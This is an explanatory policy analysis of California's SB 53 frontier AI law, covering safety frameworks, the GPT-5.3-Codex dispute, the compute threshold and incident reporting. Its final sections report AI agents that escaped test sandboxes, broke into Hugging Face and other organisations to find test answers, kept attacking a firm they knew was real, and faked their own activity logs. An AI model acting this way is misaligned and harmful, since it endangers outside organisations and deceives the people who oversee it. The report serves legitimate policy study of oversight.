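SB 53 names no specific tests, so less of it can become outdated, and a company can adopt a better test by editing its own framework. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report how their internal models score on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test AI research and software engineering. They add that the most capable models may already be approaching the maximum scores, which would make the results less informative. If California had written these benchmarks into SB 53 in 2025, companies might now have to keep reporting less and less useful scores until the Legislature amended the law.

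In an October 2026 report for AEI, a think tank, John Bailey argues that legislatures should begin by requiring transparency, because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology.

The drawback is that a company can promise very little. Suppose one developer writes that it will not release a model with dangerous hacking skills until it has installed four named safeguards, while its rival promises safeguards "proportionate to the risk". The Attorney General can check whether the four safeguards were in place, but would struggle to prove that the rival's were disproportionate. The more careful company therefore takes on more legal risk. The Act requires a "compliant document", and the Attorney General could argue that a nearly empty framework isn't one, but the Act doesn't define how much detail is enough.

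Singer and colleagues write that California faces choices as it implements the law, including how detailed frameworks should be, and they expect the early choices to shape how the state manages AI risk for years. It is unclear who would decide the level of detail. The Act doesn't let any agency write rules about the contents of frameworks, and the state's yearly review covers only the definitions of which models and developers are in scope. Companies will decide for themselves unless the Attorney General challenges them.

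### What the developers published

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on an online portal that made the text hard to download or copy. SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks "clearly and conspicuously" but doesn't specify a format. Such a portal slightly inconveniences someone reading one framework, but it is more of a problem for researchers comparing several.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, which predates the law. Anthropic keeps a separate voluntary policy. If OpenAI doesn't, the wording of its main safety policy carries more legal weight.

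The model reports also differ. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Anthropic's system card was 212 pages long. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that OpenAI's release came with far fewer words and benchmarks. OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, does describe some practical safeguards, such as letting users choose which websites the model may visit for each project and warning them that internet access can lead to leaked passwords or prompt injection (instructions to the model hidden in a web page). SB 53 requires only summaries, so a few pages would probably have satisfied it, and the rest of Anthropic's 212 pages were in effect voluntary, though a longer document isn't necessarily more candid.

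### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex performed much better on coding tests than rival systems, and Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, wrote that its skill raised unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Sam Altman said it was OpenAI's first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. Within a week, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

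Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release. If so, OpenAI failed to comply with its own framework, which SB 53 prohibits.

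OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law and that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified its intention in the model's safety report. According to that report, the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI's tests and its internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

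Critics attacked both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which sponsored the bill, wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous" to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before releasing the model. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests.

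The critics have the stronger argument about timing. A company that explains a safety rule on the day it relies on the explanation will appear to have fitted the rule to the product, and OpenAI could easily have amended the framework a week earlier. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI broke the law, because that depends on how a court would read the original sentence. The good-faith exemption might not help, since it applies to false statements and the Act has no similar exemption for failing to follow a framework. However, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and a reasonable misreading would presumably count as less severe.

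Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". The case also shows that companies have an incentive to keep their frameworks vague, since the Midas Project would have had nothing to cite if the framework had lacked a specific rule for high cybersecurity risk.

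Even so, SB 53 improved on the situation in 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. That dispute was also about ambiguous wording, but the pledge was voluntary and no official could rule on it. This time the Attorney General could investigate and sue. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. This is normal for a prosecutor, but it leaves other companies unsure how closely they must follow their own frameworks. If the state decided not to act, publicly explaining why would still help them.

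The first official figures will come after the law's first year. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both will release only anonymised totals, which are unlikely to settle disputes about a particular company.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a bill it had not supported until after Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request followed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor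 them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. It made the request in the last days of the legislative session, when it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act. Whatever its motives, OpenAI identified a weakness in SB 53, which requires little specific information about models before their release.

### Internal use

If a developer allows an unreleased model to approve changes to the code that trains its successor, SB 53 doesn't require a model report, because no third party has access to the model. The developer's framework must describe how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally". But the developer decides what counts as extensive and doesn't have to announce that it has reached that point, so the public might learn nothing about this use.

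The state might learn something from the company's next confidential summary. But the company must send a summary only of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. If it had not reassessed the risk since the change, it could argue that it had nothing new to send. It could also propose a reasonable schedule with an interval longer than three months.

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions that would reveal such a change. They focus on models that perform "privileged tasks", meaning work that materially shapes a developer's research, development or infrastructure. These include models also sold to the public, since a company can give the same model much more access and freedom inside its own systems. The table compares their four categories with what SB 53 requires.

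| Category | Examples of what Charnock and colleagues want to know | What SB 53 requires on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, how they score on tests of AI research, and what share of the computing used to run models internally goes to them | A description of how the company sets and assesses its thresholds for dangerous capabilities |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work without human steering, and how many changes to the training pipeline an expert reviews | Nothing specific |
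| Safety mitigations | Which safeguards are in place, how the company has tried to defeat them, and how the models score on tests for misaligned behaviour | A description of the company's approach to safeguards, including against models that evade oversight |
| Governance | Which uses the company forbids, who has access, and how it responds to worrying behaviour | A description of its internal governance and response to incidents, and an anonymous channel for covered employees |

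SB 53 comes closest to the proposal on safety mitigations and governance, where it requires companies to publish their general approach. It is weakest on usage. A framework describes what a company intends to do, while most of the proposed questions concern what is happening now. A company might truthfully write that experts review important changes to its training code, but a reader would learn much more from knowing that experts reviewed 90% of those changes last year and 40% this year.

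Some of these facts are sensitive. If a company disclosed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal models, rivals might speed up their own research, much as they do in Ding's model of safety warnings. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish only a rough summary of such figures, or give them to regulators and evaluators in confidence. They would also let companies delay publishing how an internal model relates to public ones, because this could reveal a new training run. Companies already disclose some comparable information voluntarily. OpenAI has said that its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions, and Anthropic disclosed that it tested Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before giving its staff wide access.

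For companies unwilling to answer every question, Charnock and colleagues pick out four that they think offer large benefits at little cost:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- how the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
- which safeguards are in place
- what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how

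This is a sensible start, but it leaves out how long models work without human steering. That is one of the most direct signs of how far a company has automated its research, and disclosing whether it is minutes, hours or days would reveal few secrets.

Charnock and colleagues want a new report whenever a company's internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. They prefer a separate document to a section in a system card, because a company may go months without a release while its internal use keeps changing. A report could be brief if little had changed. They acknowledge that "significant change" needs a clearer definition, and that frequent reports might be rushed. They did not estimate the cost, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models.

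Charnock and colleagues' proposal doesn't solve the problem of verification. They accept that a developer could understate its risks if nobody can check, but think it has only weak incentives to do so because regulators could later use its published framework against it. This is somewhat optimistic, because the framework records the company's plans, while the facts about internal use go into summaries that the public can't see. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily allowed a stronger check by letting METR examine the most capable models they were using internally and assess the risks across all four companies.

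Supporters of SB 53 have high expectations for the information it sends to the state. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for keeping the state informed enough to deal with new risks as they appear. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* calls the combination of quarterly summaries, framework updates and incident reports a "continuous feedback loop".

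The Act lets officials share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government, but this permission doesn't cover companies' summaries about internal use. Only staff with a specific need to know may read those summaries, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish even anonymised totals from them. Tight security is reasonable for documents that might describe weaknesses in a company's defences, but "trust but verify" is meant to give lawmakers evidence for better rules, and they may never see this evidence.

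The office could improve the summaries without a new law. It already runs a portal where companies submit them, linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The Act lists what an incident report must contain but has no such list for internal-use summaries, so nothing in it appears to prevent the office from adding optional questions to the form and revising them as research advances. Companies could refuse to answer, but officials would know which questions they had refused.

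## The 10^26 training-compute threshold

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations comes from a federal order of October 2023, when no publicly known model had reached it. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year were below the threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. The threshold is the law's clearest example of an outdated requirement, and one of the most important, because nearly all of the law's duties apply only to models above it.

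### How developers count operations

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text (a word or part of a word), comparing its prediction with the real text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Each token takes about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. A developer can therefore estimate the total number of operations by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

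Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward training compute. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of Llama's total. It matched or beat Llama on most of the standard tests for which DeepSeek published results.

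A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware it uses. One Nvidia H100 chip performs up to about 10^15 operations a second in a number format commonly used for training, and a well-run job might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 50,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in 58 days. If each chip cost $2 an hour to rent, the run would cost about $140 million.

Lawmakers liked this measure because companies can calculate it before training, when they can't yet test the model's abilities. A company knows how many chips and how much text it plans to use, so it can tell in advance whether a rule will apply. The expense of training at this scale also keeps most startups and universities out of scope. For years the count tracked capability fairly well, since developers using similar methods got better models by using more computing power, but that relationship depends on the methods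 staying similar.

### From the executive order to state law

President Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies that were developing, or intended to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their red-teaming. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, the leading model at the time, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the general threshold was roughly five times that amount. It was also provisional, because the order told the Commerce Department to write its own technical definition and update it regularly.

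In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring companies to report each quarter any training run above 10^26 operations that they had carried out or planned to carry out within six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The bureau never finalised the rule. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Because the threshold rested on that order, the executive branch could revise it without Congress, but could also abolish it the same way.

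By then California's legislature had already copied the number into SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, as well as versions of them fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have set the compute figure from 2027. In his veto message Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but gave no agency the power to change it. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure.

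The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. But the developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold after considering its test results, its autonomy and how many businesses use it. California officials have no such discretion, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside SB 53's definition however capable it is.

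### Frontier models below the line

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an essay on tracking AI progress. Radar Digital reports in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that many had used far fewer and that outsiders tend to overestimate the figure.

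Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms account for most of the recent gains in capability. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he predicts that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research. Kaplan still thinks computing power is perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A laboratory's total computing use can therefore keep rising while its largest single run stays below the legal threshold.

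Anthropic gave no figures for individual models, and outsiders have few ways to work them out. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post, backslashN (2026) noted Anthropic's clarification that its totals include reinforcement learning and other later training, which SB 53 also counts. Vladimir Nesov, who regularly estimates the size of unreleased and undocumented models, replied that the statement probably applied to Claude Opus 4.5 through 4.8, while the stronger Mythos and Fable models may have exceeded the threshold. He had previously guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for the Opus 4 series, but now suspects he assumed the wrong number format and too much training text per parameter.

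Anthropic had a reason to publicise the point, because it has been asking lawmakers since June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25. That change would bind its competitors, but it would also bring more of Anthropic's own models under the law, and a company hoping to avoid regulation would have done better to keep quiet. SB 53 doesn't require developers to tell anyone how many operations they used to train a model, so lawmakers learned that the law's central definition was out of date from a voluntary essay and a social media post.

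*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers need only a sixth of the operations to get the same result one year later. The table applies this rate to a result that first took 10^26 operations, and shows a threefold rate for comparison.

| Time since the first result | Operations needed at a sixfold yearly gain | Operations needed at a threefold yearly gain |
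|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Three years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

Lawmakers have used the 10^26 threshold for about three years. Even at the slower rate, a capability that would have required a reportable training run in late 2023 would now take less than 4% of that computing power. The sixfold estimate averages results from many tests, and efficiency may improve faster for some skills than for others, so the bottom row does not measure how much computing power a developer would now need to build a model with a particular dangerous ability.

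The table concerns a fixed result, while the best models keep improving. A company can use efficiency gains to train a more capable model with the same number of operations, in which case its newest models would stay above the threshold and only models that merely match its older ones would fall below. Kaplan's statement shows that new frontier models have fallen below it as well, though the strongest may still be covered. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods Anthropic developed afterwards make training three times as efficient. If so, a developer using those methods would need roughly the threshold amount of compute, 10^26 operations, to match Fable 5.

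### Covered companies with uncovered models

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has "trained or initiated the training" of a model above the threshold (quoted by FPF), and the Act sets no expiry date for that status. A company that has crossed the threshold once remains a frontier developer even if all its later models are smaller. If Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, Anthropic is still covered, and because its revenue exceeds $500 million, it also has the heavier duties.

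However, most of those duties, including the public model reports, apply only to "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If Anthropic trained its next model with 8 × 10^25 operations, it would still be a frontier developer but might not have to publish a report on that model, however capable the model was.

California's legislators created this gap late in the process. In September 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed an amendment "excluding foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold". Foundation models are general-purpose models trained on broad data, so before this change the bill also applied to a covered company's smaller general-purpose models. The amendment spared companies from assessing the catastrophic risks of minor products, but it also made the law depend on the assumption that a company's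 most dangerous models are the ones trained with the most compute.

The gap affects how much credit SB 53 deserves for documents companies have already published. If Claude Opus 4.6 fell below the threshold, as Nesov guesses, its 212-page system card was entirely voluntary. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI defended its reading of its own framework and did not publicly argue that the model was too small for the law to apply. Another developer could make that argument, and watchdog groups would have no figures to challenge it with.

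A company that has never crossed the threshold has no duties under the Act, however high its revenue. If Kaplan's prediction is right, a new company that adopts efficient methods from the start could realistically be in this position.

The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a base model, 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning before release and 1.5 × 10^25 on an update six months later. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, so the updated model is a frontier model although the original release was not. An outside firm that makes small changes to another developer's frontier model probably doesn't become a frontier developer, because the Act's definition requires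 the firm itself to have used, or to intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold.

Distillation is harder to classify. A developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", which can transfer much of the teacher's ability using a fraction of the compute. If the teacher took 3 × 10^26 operations and the student took 2 × 10^25, SB 53's wording suggests that only the second figure counts for the student, because the student is a new model rather than a modification of the teacher. The Act does not mention distillation, however. A regulator could argue that the teacher's training was effectively part of the student's, but a company would have good grounds to disagree.

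The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this problem by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, though later amendments brought the law closer to California's. The EU AI Act partly addresses it by counting the computing power used to generate synthetic training data. This would include running the teacher model to generate data for the student, but not clearly the much larger amount of computing power used to train the teacher.

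None of these counts includes the computing power a model uses after training. A company can make a system much more capable without further training by giving the model more time to reason, connecting it to tools or running thousands of copies together.

### Lowering the number

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reports that California's AB 1, introduced on December 7, 2026, would reduce SB 53's threshold to 10^25, the figure Anthropic favours. This would bring many efficient models back under the law. But developers would offset the tenfold reduction in about 15 months if efficiency improved sixfold each year, or in about 25 months if it improved threefold.

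David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations would burden small developers. He said on November 30 that established laboratories could absorb the expense more easily than their smaller rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The article puts leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure showed that 10^27 is far too high for most of its 2026 models, although other companies may use more.

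Sacks makes a better point about the future. Responding in October to a draft federal bill with the same threshold, he predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At the rental price used earlier, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, and it will cost less as chips improve. A fixed threshold can thus miss efficient frontier models while catching ordinary models from companies that could not have afforded such a run in 2023. Adding a revenue test, as SB 53 does for its heavier duties, would answer most of Sacks's objection, but it would not help with frontier models that need even less computing power.

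### Choosing companies by what they can do, earn or spend

A legislature could instead regulate any model with a specified dangerous ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Such a rule would target the danger directly and would never need adjusting as training becomes more efficient. But a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, perhaps after its staff have begun using it, and the law would have to specify which test to use. A test can become too easy within months. Testers may also miss an ability by using the wrong prompts, and a company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason not to look very hard. Kaplan doubts that pretraining loss would work as a limit on its own and favours combining several measures, which would make the threshold harder to evade but also harder for a company to predict.

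Others would first decide which companies to cover. In a May 2026 letter to President Trump, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) argued that a threshold based only on a model's characteristics may become obsolete, because today's systems get their abilities from a combination of models, computing power and scaffolding (the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks). It proposed government review for developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past 12 months or earned at least $500 million a year from AI. Affiliates' spending and revenue would count too, so a company could not avoid review by splitting itself up.

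Because a company needs to meet only one of ARI's two tests to face review, one test can become outdated without releasing every company. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to companies that meet both the compute test and the revenue test, so a company that falls short on either avoids them. Michigan's House Bill 4668 also sets two conditions. According to Reason Foundation, the bill has no compute threshold and would cover any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model.

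Revenue is easy to audit, but a developer could build a dangerous model years before it earns enough to meet a revenue threshold. Safe Superintelligence, an AI lab founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before releasing a product. A revenue threshold would also miss state-backed developers and those that give their models away.

A test based on research spending would cover such companies, and it fits Kaplan's account of where the computing power goes. ARI's test covers spending on "frontier model training", so someone would still have to define a frontier model, and a company could perhaps leave out its experiments, its data generation and the failed runs from which it learned to train efficiently. A test based on all AI research and development would include this spending, but it would require rules on how to divide the cost of shared data centres and staff, and a company that designs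 its own chips could report lower costs than one that rents them. The most efficient developers might still fall below the threshold. DeepSeek calculated the rental cost of training V3 at under $6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

A company-level test based on total research spending or revenue still seems better for public reporting than a compute threshold alone. Large AI companies are few and easy to identify, and their total research budgets are less likely to shrink as algorithms improve. The rule would also have to require these companies to report on their most capable models, whatever their size, or the gap in SB 53 would remain. A compute threshold could stay as an additional trigger to cover a company with little revenue that starts an unusually large training run.

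California is considering going further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow. With universal standards, lawmakers would not have to decide which companies to cover, at least for simple duties. But the recommendations also include independent testing throughout a model's development, which would be very expensive for a small firm, so lawmakers would probably still need a threshold for that requirement.

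Finally, a legislature can let an agency change the threshold. An agency could act faster than lawmakers, but it could also set the threshold too high under industry pressure, or change it so often that companies could not plan. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53's definitions, and its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. Under Public.Law's text of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department should keep the definition of "frontier model" focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If it follows that instruction closely, it might recommend raising the threshold as the best models improve, even though models left below it could have abilities that were alarming a year earlier. The department will also have to judge where the frontier is without a right to know how much computing power any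 company used.

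## Incident reporting and the AI agent escapes of 2026

On July 21, 2026, less than seven months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from one of its test environments and broken into Hugging Face's servers. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but California officials concluded that this incident did not qualify. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents in the following weeks, and the law didn't cover those either.

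### How the incidents became public

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet, although the company had tried to prevent both. Starting on July 10, they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. They obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

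Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on July 19, made the connection on July 20 and published an account on July 21. An OpenAI team had already seen agents exchanging messages and getting online in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know how significant this was.

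OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations in six of them. The earliest incidents dated from April. These were not quite escapes, because a misunderstanding with an outside contractor had left an internet connection open. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and they mostly thought the real systems were part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model got into a company's database and continued its attack after recognising that the company was real. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

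Anthropic identified the incidents on July 24, contacted the three organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

In early August, OpenAI disclosed two more escapes on the same day that the UK's AI Security Institute reported one from its own testing, according to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026). The company did not promptly announce other cases. Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, which Mission Local noted was previously undisclosed. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two more cases that came to light late. In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, and in June an Australian government health portal was breached.

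### Applying SB 53's definition

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- **Weight theft:** someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, resulting in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** harm results from a catastrophic risk, as the Act defines it, that has materialised.
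- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" on its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has been hurt or the damage is enormous. If a foreign government stole an unreleased model, the developer would not have to report it unless the theft led to an injury. The Act's whistleblower chapter has a slightly wider definition that also covers theft of model weights if it damages property, but lawmakers did not use that definition for reporting.

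The table applies the definition to the two best-documented events.

| Element | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic's models at three organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Death or bodily injury | None known | None known |
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No | No |
| Deception of the developer | Probably | No sign of it |
| Outside a test designed to elicit that deception | Probably | Probably |
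| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed | Doubtful |
| Model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Not public | Not public |
| Did SB 53 require a report? | Possibly | Almost certainly not |

Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyzed the Hugging Face break-in in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, shortly after OpenAI's first announcement. They wrote that the public could not yet tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local reported that METR's investigation found in late August that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This finding makes deception easier to prove.

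Commentators disagree about whether the test setting exempts the event. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. The wording supports them, because it covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test measured hacking skill. Some of the agents' unauthorised communication also began in training runs, which were not evaluations. The exclusion better fits an earlier case, in April, when an early version of Mythos broke out of an isolated system after an Anthropic researcher challenged it to do so.

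Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to establish, and a lawyer could reasonably argue either side. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. Both happened here, but such conduct counts only if it could foreseeably cause mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in was too far removed from a disaster on that scale, since it injured nobody and cost little. But the Act refers to increased risk, not to harm already done, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" for the world.

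A company's lawyers have another reason to decide that such an event doesn't qualify. The state must ask for "the reasons the incident qualifies" on its form, so a developer reporting under the deception category would have to write that its model had deceived it and that catastrophic risk had increased. The report is exempt from public-records requests, but it might still be used in a lawsuit.

Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the models deceived Anthropic, which had itself given them false information about their surroundings. One model knowingly continued to attack a real company, but that doesn't matter under SB 53. Unless there is physical injury or a catastrophe, the law's definition of a critical safety incident covers only how a model treats its developer, not what it does to outsiders.

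Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's emergency office, testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. OpenAI and METR published their full reports more than two weeks later. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the break-in. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so New York's 72-hour deadline would not have required a report on an event outside that definition.

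If the agents had disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had died, OpenAI would have had to report a loss of control within 15 days. If it had discovered an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have had 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report to the state could still have been very short, because the Act requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether the company was using the model internally. OpenAI's voluntary post of July 21 contained considerably more. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know, including how well OpenAI had secured the test environment, how long it took to notice the breach and whether it had seen similar behaviour before.

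### Other American disclosure duties

The Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, September 16, 2026) found no broad American requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, though several general laws cover some cases.

Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly listed in July. Even for a listed developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars, an intrusion that affected a few hundred rows of a third party's database might not be material.

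All 50 US states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. This duty mostly falls on the organisation that holds the data, which in an agent escape would be the victim, not the developer. Anthropic's review exposed a weakness in relying on victims, who cannot report an intrusion they haven't noticed.

The Federal Trade Commission could use its power over deceptive claims to punish a company for concealing known weaknesses, but officials would not learn about an incident this way when it happened. Merken and Scarcella mention a federal bill that would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor described it as a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill".

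### The dispute over Europe's AI Act

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must report "serious incidents" to the office without undue delay. LawAI argues that it is uncertain when this duty applies, because legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for finished AI products before they added rules for the underlying models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face case, but the Act appears to cover only physical property.

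Under the Commission's guidelines, serious cybersecurity breaches also count. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported the Australian breach. LawAI believes legal uncertainty may partly explain this.

In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, as first reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said the questions concerned security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies provided voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*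 (2026). Bloomberg reported in early December that formal investigations could open that month. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

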